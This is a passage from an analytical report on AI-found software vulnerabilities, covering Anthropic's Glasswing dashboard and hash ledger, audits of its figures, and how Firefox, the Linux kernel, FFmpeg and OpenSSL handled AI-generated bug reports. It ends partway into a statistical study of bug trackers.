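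The patch count also contains errors. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without a public advisory, so Anthropic has to use Claude to look for the change and probably misses some. Anthropic also defines a patch in two ways. The dashboard counts fixes that maintainers have "created and released", but the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that a patch has "landed" after the report, which could mean it has been merged but not yet released.

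### What the 94.2% measures

The 94.2% is a reviewer-validated rate in which duplicates and flaws that maintainers will not fix count as successes. It is still a considerable achievement for the models, given that maintainers were complaining about invented functions a year earlier.

The 94.2% rate also comes from an unusual sample, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious. In May, Claude had rated about nine in ten of the reviewed findings as high or critical, compared with 27% of all candidates. The share of real bugs among the other 31,590 candidates could be higher or lower, so applying the 94.2% rate to them to get some 30,000 more real vulnerabilities would be a guess. The rate doesn't describe most of the reports maintainers receive from Anthropic either, because 3,225 of the 5,087 had no such review. Anthropic says these may include false positives.

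The rise in the rate is poor evidence that the models have become more accurate. On 26 August the firms had reviewed 5,008 findings and judged 4,576 real, or 91.4%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By 2 November the number reviewed had grown by 1,368, but the number judged real had grown by 1,433, which is 65 more. This raised the rate to 94.2%, although accepting every new finding would have raised it only to 93.2%. Either the firms reversed some earlier rejections, or Anthropic removed some rejected findings from the count. Anthropic's notes on changes between updates do not mention either change.

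The dashboard doesn't show what share of reports maintainers confirmed. Its "acknowledged" stage includes both accepted and rejected reports, and the next stage is "patched". This omission matters a great deal if other projects resemble curl, whose maintainers found that 91% of the reports in one Anthropic batch described real problems but only 11% described vulnerabilities.

Anthropic describes the number of true positives as one proxy for impact and the number of patches as a more reliable one, though slow to change. It warns that the firms may have accepted some false findings and rejected some real ones.

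### The ledger of hashes

When Anthropic published its first totals, it withheld the details of nearly all the findings. The security technologist Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that something about the data seemed fishy, and that asking the public to trust the company was a big problem. Anthropic could hardly publish the details without helping attackers, so it publishes a ledger of cryptographic hashes, which lets outsiders check later that the company has not changed its account of the findings.

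A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one, and nobody can practically work back from the string to the file. Suppose Claude had found the oversized-header flaw in the image library. Anthropic would put the project's name, the place in the code, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the severity ratings into one file. It would then run the hash function SHA-3-512 on that file and publish the resulting 128 characters, from which attackers would learn nothing about the flaw.

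Anthropic would publish the file once the library's volunteers had released their fix and the waiting period had passed. Anyone could then run the same function on it and compare the result with the string in the ledger. If Anthropic had meanwhile changed the file's severity rating from medium to high, the strings would not match.

Anthropic also promises never to remove a hash. When it withdraws a finding, the entry stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. This safeguard keeps the company from quietly deleting its failures, and most publishers of vulnerability statistics offer nothing like it.

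A hash in Anthropic's ledger proves only that a description existed, not that the finding is correct. The commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, so proving that Anthropic found a flaw first would require an independently saved copy of the ledger. The ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the number of candidates.

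### Why the November totals went down

Between its 2 October and 2 November updates, Anthropic lowered its totals for all reports, reports without review, and acknowledgements. It had discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated others it had made. It marked these in the ledger and stopped counting them, along with some it had withdrawn.

The ledger's statuses give an idea of the scale. The August figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and most of the November figures come from EconoTimes.

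| Status in the ledger | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 2,096 | 4,870 |
| Fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicate | 2 | 1,654 |
| Not yet reported | 191 | 189 |
| All entries | 2,736 | 7,349 |

Two of the November figures follow from the others. The 5,087 "disclosed" entries must include the 217 fixed ones, because otherwise the categories would add up to more than the total number of entries. So 4,870 disclosed entries have no fix, and the remaining 189 entries are unreported.

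Most of the duplicates probably came from the reports that no firm had reviewed. EconoTimes writes that, according to Anthropic's announcement of 8 October, maintainers who had asked for bulk submissions had received nearly 5,000 unverified reports. By 2 November the dashboard listed 3,225 unreviewed reports. The drop of roughly 1,700 is close to the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, and Anthropic lowered other totals but not its count of reviewed reports. If this is right, about a third of the unreviewed reports repeated something Anthropic had already found.

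The correction makes Anthropic's dashboard a more accurate count of distinct flaws, but the total now reflects less of the work the reports caused. When a maintainer received the same flaw twice, the total includes only one of the reports, even though the maintainer had to read both and notice that they matched.

### What VulnCheck's audits found

Garrity's September audit is the most critical reading of the ledger. He noticed that withdrawn and duplicate entries together outnumbered fixed ones by 247 to 202, and wrote that this made him question Anthropic's true positive rate, then 91.4%. The gap is much wider in the November figures, at 2,073 to 217.

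Anthropic's definitions make this comparison much weaker. A duplicate in the ledger can be a real flaw that has a second entry. An entry may be withdrawn because the finding was wrong, but also because the issue was already known or because somebody edited the text, which gives the file a new hash and a new entry. Many entries never went through the review that the rate measures. Anthropic does not break down the 419 withdrawals by reason, so readers cannot tell how many were false positives. The company could settle the question by publishing a total for each reason.

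Garrity's complaint that the dashboard and the ledger disagreed is better supported. In August the dashboard showed 421 patched findings, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. A list of CVEs on the dashboard had 70 entries, compared with 82 in the main ledger, and a list of GitHub advisories had 49, compared with 77 in the ledger. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it enough.

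Anthropic's rules explain some of the mismatch. It normally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, and it lists a CVE only when that wait is over and the authority that issued the number has published the record. The overall total also includes CVEs for unpatched findings. By November, authorities had issued 230 CVEs for findings in the ledger, but the dashboard named only 95. These cover 91 findings, because four findings have two CVEs each. Of the 95 CVEs, 37 are for wolfSSL, FreeRDP or LibreOffice.

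But the waiting period cannot explain the whole gap between patched and fixed findings. The 45 days had run out by 10 October for all 421 findings patched by 26 August, yet on 2 November the ledger listed only 217 findings as fixed. Either at least 204 were late or subject to some exception, or Anthropic uses "fixed" in a sense it has not explained.

On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed its 90-day deadline without publication, and said it was giving the maintainers 30 more days. Garrity had warned of this in June, when ten findings were already past the deadline and another 168 were due to reach it within a month. He also pointed out that Anthropic updated the ledger rarely and in bulk, so a finding's public reveal date could differ from the day outsiders could first see it.

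The September audit also identified 18 findings that the projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. The June audit gives an example from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where the company Aisle had found a flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report arrived. These cases should not count towards the 629 patches, which by the glossary's definition must come after the report. They still took up maintainers' time. They also support Garrity's argument that findings lose value while they wait in a queue, and are relevant to what attackers may already know.

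VulnCheck has a commercial interest here, because customers have more reason to buy its data if they distrust what developers publish for free. Its interpretations therefore need checking, as with the withdrawn entries, but its counts come from a public ledger and the statuses it lists add up correctly. Garrity also calls tools like Claude incredibly valuable for finding vulnerabilities, even though he criticises the ledger. Some of his criticisms may have had an effect. In June he found it odd that the ledger omitted CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to introduce Mythos Preview, and the ledger now includes it.

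### Who says a flaw is severe

The widest disagreement Garrity found was over severity. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

The outside firms' ratings are much closer to Claude's. The November dashboard compares the two for 1,868 findings, and they match exactly on 88.0%. Claude rated 1,430 of these findings critical or high, and the firms kept 1,373 of them (96%) in those two grades. They were stricter about critical ratings, confirming only 170 of Claude's 302 and lowering most of the rest to high.

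The firms seemed far more sceptical in May. Of 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, they judged 1,587 to be real and kept 1,094 (69%) of those in the same two grades. Claude may have become better at rating severity since then, but the two samples also differ. The November comparison includes only findings in the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious ones, so a finding that a firm downgrades to low is less likely to be included. This selection probably raised the 96% figure a good deal.

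Anthropic says Claude's severity ratings differ from maintainers' because projects have their own severity rules, which Claude cannot see when it rates a vulnerability. This is plausible, and curl's long list of exclusions is an example of such rules. But Garrity is right that nobody can test the explanation properly, because the ledger leaves out the CVSS details behind each rating. Without them, readers cannot tell whether Claude and a maintainer disagreed about how easy an attack was, how much damage it would do, or which scale to use.

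The maintainers' ratings also don't come from a random sample. Most are for reports where a maintainer has published a security advisory, and people rarely write advisories for flaws they consider trivial. Across all reports, maintainers might therefore rate an even smaller share as high or critical. Claude's share would be lower too, because it rated few of the unreviewed reports as serious.

In May, Anthropic used the firms' ratings to project that its scans had found nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities in open-source code. The projection would probably have been lower with maintainers' ratings. From January 2027, the rating will also set Anthropic's disclosure deadline, so volunteers will have 15 fewer days before disclosure if the rating is too high and nobody corrects it.

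### What other programmes count

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent built by the company's DeepMind and Project Zero teams, has a longer public history than Anthropic's programme. Its first published batch, in August 2025, consisted of 20 vulnerabilities in open-source software. The agent found and reproduced the flaws by itself, and people verified them before Google reported them (Çelebi, 2025, *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*). Google withheld the details because maintainers had not yet fixed any of the flaws (iTnews, *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*).

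| Programme and date | Candidates | Checked before reporting | Reported | Accepted as vulnerabilities by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's open-source scans, November 2026 | 37,966 | 6,376 | 5,087 | no total | 629 |
| Glasswing partners, May 2026 | no total | no total | does not apply | more than 10,000 "found" | no total |
| Big Sleep's first batch, August 2025 | no total | all, by people | 20 | no total | 0 at the time |

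The figure of 20 counts only Big Sleep reports that had passed human review. Without knowing how many candidates the reviewers rejected, readers cannot calculate a reviewer-validated rate. Maintainers who received one of the 20 reports did, however, know that a person had checked it, an assurance that most of Anthropic's reports lack. Google's *A summer of security* directs readers to a public issue tracker for the flaws that Big Sleep has disclosed. Outsiders can examine individual cases there, but the tracker by design omits findings that are still private or never became reports.

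By contrast, the Glasswing partners' total is very large, but Anthropic does not break it down into candidates, confirmed vulnerabilities and fixes, and the partners judged their own findings. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, is one of the few partners with separate figures. Its team found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considers the false positive rate better than that of human testers. Cloudflare's engineers know which parts of their system an attacker can reach, so their verdicts may be better informed than a hired reviewer's, but they also have less reason to publish false positives.

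OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, opened a similar programme for trusted partners on 7 May 2026, according to *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The June scan of curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, had produced 22 reported issues and one confirmed vulnerability by the time Stenberg wrote about it. These figures reflect the maintainer's verdict, which Anthropic's dashboard lacks, but they cover only one project and include neither the candidates nor the fixes.

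Microsoft's statement in Anthropic's May update covers only the last stage, patching. The company expected its number of new patches to "continue trending larger for some time." The number of patches is close to what matters for users, but Microsoft's figure does not separate flaws found by AI from the rest, and it leaves out the false alarms its engineers had to dismiss.

Companies can patch their own code much faster than an outside finder can get volunteers to patch theirs. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, customers used the product to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Anthropic attributes the difference to customers fixing their own code, without coordinated disclosure. The comparison is rough, because customers decided for themselves what counted as a vulnerability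 and may have fixed the easy ones first.

### The rise in published CVEs

The CVE catalogue provides a check that is independent of any one developer's records. Epoch AI (2026) counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Linux and Mozilla, and excluded the rest to avoid noisy entries from less reputable sources. The highest monthly total before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April was about 490. The total reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

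Epoch AI's wider dataset covers every organisation that issues CVEs and runs to the start of December.

| Month | High or critical | All CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1,718 | 4,235 |
| January 2026 | 2,035 | 4,275 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 | 5,649 |
| July 2026 | 5,421 | 9,756 |
| October 2026 | 8,492 | 17,001 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 | 17,223 |

The number of severe CVEs in October 2026 was almost five times that of a year earlier. Their share of the total stayed at a little under half from January to November, so trivial flaws do not account for the increase if the published ratings are right. Google's threat researchers also saw a steep rise, from 5,045 disclosures in January to 10,740 in August, according to Greig. Epoch AI's counts for the same months were 4,275 and 12,252.

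These numbers are strong evidence that people are finding and publishing many more vulnerabilities, but weaker evidence of why. Epoch AI thinks it almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the rise, but notes that more people may also have started looking. CVE dates show when vulnerabilities were published, not when they were found, and organisations differ in what they register. When the Linux kernel project began issuing its own CVEs in 2024, it assigned them to thousands of bug fixes. Old counts can also be revised. Epoch AI first put June's count at more than 3.5 times the earlier record, then lowered this to a little more than three times after revisions raised the 2025 figures.

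Anthropic's own open-source scans account for very little of the rise in published CVEs. From April to November 2026, organisations published about 61,000 more CVEs than in the same months of 2025. Even if all 230 CVEs for the ledger's findings were published in that period, they would make up 0.4% of the increase. The rest must come from other finders, from vendors searching their own products, including Glasswing's partners, and from changes in record-keeping, such as GitHub assigning CVE numbers to old advisories. In August, on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity and the host wondered where all the Glasswing vulnerabilities were, since they should have been going public by then.

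Tracing findings through the CVE catalogue is hard because it has no standard way to credit a finder. In April, VulnCheck searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and found 75. Of these, 40 credited the company's researchers or their collaborators, and the other 35 were flaws in Anthropic's own tools and related software. Only one had an explicit link to Glasswing. Of the 40 credited CVEs, 28 were in the Firefox browser, and none of them is on the dashboard's November list.

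## How other projects fared, from Firefox to small volunteer teams

Firefox has so many of those CVEs largely because Mozilla, its developer, worked directly with Anthropic. Mozilla has paid engineers and a security team, and it has published its own figures. Other well-known projects received reports of AI-found flaws under different conditions. The Linux kernel has thousands of contributors but little control over who contacts it. Volunteers maintain the video library FFmpeg, and a foundation with technical staff maintains OpenSSL.

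### Firefox

In early 2026, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 search Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from web pages. Within twenty minutes, the model reported a use-after-free, a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed the flaw, and the company filed it in Mozilla's bug tracker with a patch Claude wrote. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine. Anthropic writes that Mozilla encouraged it to submit all its findings in bulk without checking each one, even if nobody was sure that a crash mattered for security.

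Anthropic went on to scan nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports. In *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, Mozilla counts 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, and 90 other bugs. These add up to 112, so every report seems to have identified a real bug. Mozilla fixed all 22 vulnerabilities by Firefox 148, and most of the other bugs by the time it published the figures.

The confirmation rate was therefore 20%, not far above the 15 to 16% that curl recorded for public reports in April. Yet Mozilla was very pleased, and contrasted these reports with the false positives that had burdened other projects. It stressed the minimal test cases, which let its engineers reproduce each crash quickly, and they began merging fixes within hours. A report that is quick to check does little harm if it describes an ordinary bug, and Mozilla wanted to fix many of those too. Stenberg,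 by contrast, found OSS Scanner's bugs in curl too trivial to be worth the effort, although 91% of the findings were real.

*Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the search system Mozilla then built for itself. It runs many copies of a model at once, each searching one file on its own virtual machine. The model has to write and run a test that triggers the suspected flaw, which weeds out speculation. Mozilla's earlier experiments with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, in which the models only read the code, had produced too many false positives to be practical. The new system also compares findings with known bugs before engineers triage them. One flaw it found resembles the one involving the image library's oversized header. A web page can overflow a 16-bit number by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table, which fuzzers had missed for years.

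Using Mythos Preview, the system found 271 of the bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Outside reporters submitted only 41 of the 423. Mozilla could therefore decide when most of its new work arrived, which curl could do only by refusing new reports. Even so, more than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla mentions long days over several months.

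Anthropic says 271 is more than ten times the number found with Opus 4.6 for Firefox 148. Mozilla credits both the newer model and improvements it made to its methods in the meantime, so the comparison probably overstates the difference between the models. Mozilla does not say how many candidates its system or its engineers rejected, so outsiders cannot calculate a confirmation rate for the second round.

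Mozilla also judges reports differently from curl. It rates a bug as high severity if the crash shows certain symptoms, such as a use-after-free, and assumes that a determined attacker could exploit it. It generally doesn't build an attack to check, because it prefers to spend the time finding and fixing more bugs. A single high-severity bug usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, since an attacker must also escape the sandbox, which confines the code handling a web page. Anthropic tested how many of the earlier findings Opus 4.6 could exploit. After several hundred attempts costing about $4,000, the model had succeeded with two, and only in a test environment without the sandbox. A team with less money for repairs might have used a stricter standard and confirmed far fewer vulnerabilities from the same list.

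A count of CVEs would miss most of this work because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally. It listed 316 of them in Firefox 150 under three CVEs.

### The Linux kernel

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs on most web servers and every Android phone. In *Linux in the Land of LLMs*, Greg Kroah-Hartman counts 5,221 developers and more than 375 employers contributing to the kernel in 2025. He maintains its stable releases and has belonged to its security team since the team was created in 2005. Only a small share of those developers handles the reports sent to the team's private mailing list.

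In 2025, he said there was about one AI-hallucinated report a week, which he called "not bad" compared with other projects (LWN's *Quote of the week*, 2025). In March 2026, he told The Register that "the world switched" about a month earlier and that the reports were now real, according to PC Gamer.

Willy Tarreau, another kernel maintainer, said in a comment that Willison (2026) quotes that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, probably ten a week over the past year, and five to ten a day since the beginning of 2026. He attributed the first increase entirely to slop, which implies about seven bad reports a week, compared with Kroah-Hartman's figure of one. They may have been thinking of different months, and both were speaking from memory or rough impressions. They agree about the change in 2026, which is far larger than this discrepancy.

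Most of the new reports are correct, according to Tarreau, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them. But most don't belong on the list. According to the team's guide for reporters, they describe ordinary bugs and come from people who don't know the kernel's threat model, which defines the attackers and harms the kernel defends against. A developer of systemd, which manages background services on many Linux machines, described the same pattern in a discussion started by hanno (2026). The developer said the quality of reports to systemd had risen sharply in late 2025, but the models often mistook real bugs for security issues.

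The next problem was duplicate reports, which Tarreau said he was seeing daily for the first time. In May, Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator and lead developer, called the private list "almost entirely unmanageable". Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports...* explains that researchers were running the same tools on the same code and could not see what others had already sent. Maintainers spent their time pointing people to fixes merged weeks before. Torvalds argued that bugs found by AI are practically by definition not secret. He told researchers to read the documentation and write a patch if they wanted to be useful.

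But at a conference the same month, Torvalds described AI-found bugs as "short-term pain" with long-term benefits, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel Bugs*. Kroah-Hartman has his own bug-finding machine, which he calls Clanker T1000, and he submits fixes with the bugs it finds.

The Linux kernel's rules now treat most AI-found bugs as public. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the version that Torvalds merged in November. Someone who finds a bug with AI should send a patch through the normal public process, without explaining how to exploit the flaw. The report and the reproducer go privately to the maintainers of the affected code. The security team says that, in its experience, several researchers find the same bugs, often on the same day, so secrecy would protect nobody. curl decides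 which flaws to handle in public based on severity, but the kernel also considers how the reporter found them.

The rules also reduce the number of reports that need private handling. A bug can go through the normal process if it is in a file that nobody has touched for more than a year and that has a single maintainer, such as a driver for very old hardware. Reporters must name the exact kernel version and test their reproducer, and under the guide they should seriously doubt a finding if their tool can't produce a reproducer. The team still welcomes borderline cases because it would rather spend time on one than miss a real vulnerability.

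The team has found money for a full-time developer to help with reports, according to Kroah-Hartman in *LLMs and the kernel security process*. It has also begun to write down its threat model and asks reporters for an initial patch. Zemlin (2026) recalls in *Introducing Project Glasswing* that Kroah-Hartman, at first a sceptic, had called some of the patches "pretty good". Jim Zemlin runs the Linux Foundation, a partner in Glasswing, so he had a reason to repeat the praise. But in slides from later in the year, Kroah-Hartman warns that even the best models are wrong a quarter of the time. The warning follows an example of asking a model to fix code, so it may refer mainly to patches.

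Patches also need reviewers. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, estimated that between a third and a half of 648 patches in one release cycle were low-priority changes driven by AI. He wrote that his team was "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. The number of CVEs fixed in each release had grown from roughly 500 to more than 1,500, but the kernel project assigns CVEs so freely that this is closer to a count of fixes than of serious vulnerabilities. The article also mentions hallucinated findings, which suggests that slop has not disappeared from the kernel as completely as it has from curl.

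In November, Torvalds thought the surge might be settling down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, AI had produced more fixes than bug reports for BPF, a part of the kernel that runs small programs for tasks such as filtering network traffic. This would help triage, but it is only one part of the kernel in one release. Kicinski's complaint was about patches, so a shift from reports to fixes could leave reviewers as busy as before.

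### FFmpeg and Google

FFmpeg decodes and converts audio and video, and many companies build products on it. In late 2025, its maintainers argued publicly with Google over a flaw found by Google's AI agent Big Sleep. The flaw was in the code for a LucasArts video format and affected the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995. The maintainers called the finding "CVE slop", according to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*.

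This report described a real flaw, unlike the slop evilginx sent to curl. The maintainers objected to the division of labour, asking why a company worth trillions should use AI to search volunteers' code and then leave the volunteers to fix it. Each automated report adds to their work, even when the flaw is minor. According to TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, companies that depend on FFmpeg have often resisted paying for it.

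The maintainers thought Google's deadline made this worse. Besides the usual 90-day limit, Google was trying out a policy of announcing within a week that it had reported a vulnerability. A company can assign an engineer to meet the deadline, but a volunteer may have to spend several evenings fixing code for a format that hardly anyone uses, or be embarrassed when the vulnerability is published unfixed.

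Google's security team argues that the policy speeds up fixes and makes suppliers more accountable. A flaw in an obscure format also matters because the attacker chooses which file to send. If a program accepts any video and FFmpeg picks the decoder automatically, even a victim who has never heard of the game is exposed. The flaw is harmless only where somebody has left that decoder out or blocked the format. Leaving rarely used decoders out by default might therefore protect users with less effort than repairing them one by one, though it would annoy the few people who need them.

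FFmpeg's code also contained more serious flaws than the LucasArts one. In August 2026 Aisle announced 21 security issues there, including six new CVEs, and linked to a patch for every one. Later that month it described six high- and critical-severity CVEs, perhaps the same six. One had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and another flaw had survived for 19 years. These discoveries suggest that AI finds more than trivial flaws in FFmpeg, though they don't settle whether the LucasArts flaw deserved a volunteer's time. They also show that a project dependent on volunteers can end up with a complete set of fixes.

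The two sides could agree on a lot. Google could send a tested patch with each report and give volunteers more time to fix minor flaws, while keeping its deadline for serious ones. But Google is shortening its deadlines, and Project Zero's limit is due to fall to 30 days by 2028. With less time for fixes, it matters more who writes the patch.

### Teams with no one to spare

The smallest teams have given few detailed accounts. libexpat, ImageMagick and OctoPrint decided to join curl's summer pause, which suggests they needed relief. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down wanted more time to design patches. Their complaints are credible because Anthropic had little to gain from publishing them, but it does not name the maintainers, and it is unclear how many projects they represent or how many reports each project had received.

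Other maintainers share Stenberg's complaint about overlong reports. *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* reports that several maintainers found the length alone a burden, whether or not the vulnerability was real. An engineer at Mozilla can run the attached test case and skip most of the text, but a volunteer who has no test setup for that part of the code may have to read it all.

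Maintainers could treat the reports as less of an obligation. When Valsorda was head of security for the programming language Go, he taught new team members that they could ignore ordinary issues and proposed changes, but not vulnerability reports, because the reporter was doing them a favour by keeping the flaw confidential. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, he argues that these reports no longer deserve special treatment. His argument is strongest for flaws that several people will find within days, since one reporter's discretion is then worth little. It is weaker for a serious flaw that only one person has found. A maintainer has to read the report to tell which kind it is.

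### OpenSSL

On 27 January 2026 OpenSSL released fixes for twelve vulnerabilities, all found by Aisle's AI system. According to Tom's Hardware, one was of high severity, which is very rare for OpenSSL, and most of the others were low. Some of the flaws dated back to 1998. Schneier (2026) notes in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* that, together with three from the previous autumn, Aisle had found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with CVE numbers from 2025. Bruce Schneier, who later criticised Anthropic's unexplained totals, considered this an example of AI security research working well.

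In April, Aisle's system found five of the seven vulnerabilities in another OpenSSL release, bringing its total to 20 in about six months, or less than one a week. OpenSSL's maintainers, led by Tomáš Mráz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technical officer, validated the findings, refined the patches and coordinated releases for several versions of the library. Aisle says they thanked it for its responsible disclosure and the quality of its engagement. TechRadar's *One job where AI stepping up isn't such a problem* also quotes praise for the "high quality of the reports".

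This praise is good evidence that the maintainers valued the collaboration, but Aisle has a commercial interest in publicising it. The 20 vulnerabilities are also only Aisle's successes, so they don't provide a confirmation rate to compare with curl's or Mozilla's. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), Aisle's own account, explains that people review the fixes and disclosures by hand for prominent projects. Aisle says this review rarely changes anything, which would mean the precaution takes little work.

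OpenSSL's experience is also some evidence against the kernel team's argument that secrecy is pointless for AI-found bugs. Only one of the twelve January vulnerabilities had a second finder, a human researcher who reported it 33 days after Aisle did. According to Aisle, Anthropic reported one of the April flaws 63 days after Aisle did. A month or two of secrecy might well have protected users. But these flaws were found when fewer people had strong tools, and attackers don't report what they find. Rediscovery may be quick in the kernel today but slower in some other projects.

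The Build, a blog about the database PostgreSQL, says the project is cautious about AI-assisted analysis because it fears wasting developers' time on false positives and depending on a proprietary tool. The blog argues that three AI-found CVEs in PostgreSQL are enough to show that such tools find real bugs in mature code, and recommends running one regularly. Three CVEs do show that, but they don't resolve the concern about wasted time, which depends on how many other findings someone had to reject.

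### The cases side by side

| Project | Who deals with the reports | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Fixed | The project's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, first round | Paid engineers and security team | 112 | 22 | All 22, and most of 90 other bugs | Clearly better than earlier AI reports |
| Firefox 150, with Mythos | The same team, with over 100 code contributors for the wider effort | Found in-house | 271 | 271 | Other projects should start now |
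| Linux kernel | Security team and maintainers, many employed by companies | 5–10 a day in early 2026 | No total; most reports are ordinary bugs | No total | Mostly correct, but too many duplicates |
| FFmpeg | Volunteers | 1 disputed flaw from Google; 21 issues from Aisle | 6 CVEs among Aisle's 21 | All of Aisle's 21 | "CVE slop", about Google's finding |
| OpenSSL | Foundation staff and other maintainers | No total | 20 from Aisle | 20 | Praise for the reports |

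Paid staff clearly help. Mozilla could put more than 100 people on the problem, which no small volunteer team can do. But workforce size doesn't explain the whole pattern, because kernel maintainers complained much more than OpenSSL's did, even though the kernel has far more developers.

The number of independent senders probably matters as much. Mozilla and OpenSSL each dealt mainly with one finder, who could learn what the maintainers wanted and avoid reporting the same flaw twice. The kernel team heard from many strangers who could not see each other's reports. Hiring another person to triage would shorten the team's queue, but a public list of known bugs could prevent some of the duplicates.

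The finders also did different amounts of work. Anthropic sent Mozilla test cases and proposed patches, and OpenSSL used at least one of Aisle's fixes directly. FFmpeg's maintainers complained that Google had left the repair to them. These cases are too few to separate the effect of a patch from the effect of a well-staffed recipient. FFmpeg would offer the best comparison if its volunteers also published a verdict on Aisle's findings, since the same people received reports from both Google and Aisle.

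### Who speaks up

Stenberg's poll of other maintainers suggests that the rise in good reports extends well beyond these cases. Members confirmed it at 27 projects, including the programming languages Python and Ruby, the version-control tool git and the network analyser Wireshark. Maintainers of Vim and Node.js also backed him in an online discussion, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

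This is weak corroboration because Stenberg asked on Mastodon, a social network, and listed the projects that agreed without saying how many people answered or disagreed. The sources also overlap. Firefox and the kernel are on the list, as is HAProxy, the traffic-distribution software that Tarreau maintains. A maintainer of glibc, a basic library on most Linux systems, appears to have been both counted in the poll and quoted in the discussion. None of them gave confirmation rates.

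Projects that publish detailed accounts are not typical. Mozilla had early access to Mythos and people with time to write about it. FFmpeg's maintainers wanted companies to contribute, which gave them a reason to describe their burden publicly. A lone maintainer who is coping has little reason to write anything, and one who has given up may not read the reports.

By November, 29% of Anthropic's reports had no recorded reply. Some of these reports were recent. Some maintainers may have fixed the flaw without answering, and others may not have fixed it. Projects that don't reply are missing from the case reports, and a survey that relies on volunteers would probably miss them too. To find out what happened to the flaws, researchers would have to choose the projects first and then check their code, whether or not anyone replies.

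## Statistical studies of bug reports across many projects

*Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu et al., 2026) covers 120,918 bug reports from the public trackers of 101 open-source projects, dating from January 2024 to September 2026, and records how the maintainers responded. Most of the reports describe ordinary bugs. Liu, Lyu and colleagues picked nearly all the projects at random, so the sample includes maintainers who have never spoken publicly about AI.

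### How the study sorted the reports

The researchers listed the 100 most popular software repositories on GitHub for each of eight programming languages. They kept the 376 that were still active and had received between 500 and 4,000 issues (bug reports, feature requests and questions) in the study period. They drew 100 of these at random, added the Linux kernel, and discarded the issues that were not bug reports.

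A language model, GLM 5.3, labelled every report. A second model also labelled them all, and three reviewers settled the cases where the two disagreed. They also checked whether GLM 5.3 had recognised bug reports correctly in 500 reports, and found no mistakes. For the other labels, the reviewers would not have noticed if both models made the same error.

The most important label records AI's role in the report. A report is AI-discovered if an AI system first identified the suspected bug, and AI-assisted if a person found the problem and then used AI to investigate it or write it up. For example, if a photographer notices that the image library makes greyscale pictures too dark and asks a chatbot why, the resulting report is AI-assisted. If a company's model reads the library's code and flags the multiplication of width and height, the report is AI-discovered. A small third group contains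 reports that maintainers suspected were AI-generated but that were never confirmed to be. About 70% of AI-assisted reports began with someone using the software normally, while half of the AI-discovered ones came from reading source code.

Together these groups made up 0.7% of all bug reports in 2024, 1.9% in 2025 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. AI-discovered reports rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026, but that is fewer than four per project, and the total number of bug reports hardly changed. The flood of reports that curl and the kernel's security team described is therefore barely visible in these public trackers.

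### How often maintainers confirmed the bugs

Liu and colleagues call a report valid if maintainers confirmed the bug, invalid if they rejected it, and uncertain if they did neither. A valid report may describe a bug that is not a vulnerability, so the share of valid reports is not comparable with the share of reports that curl accepts as vulnerabilities.

| | AI-discovered | AI-assisted | Suspected AI | No known AI |
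|---|---|---|---|---|
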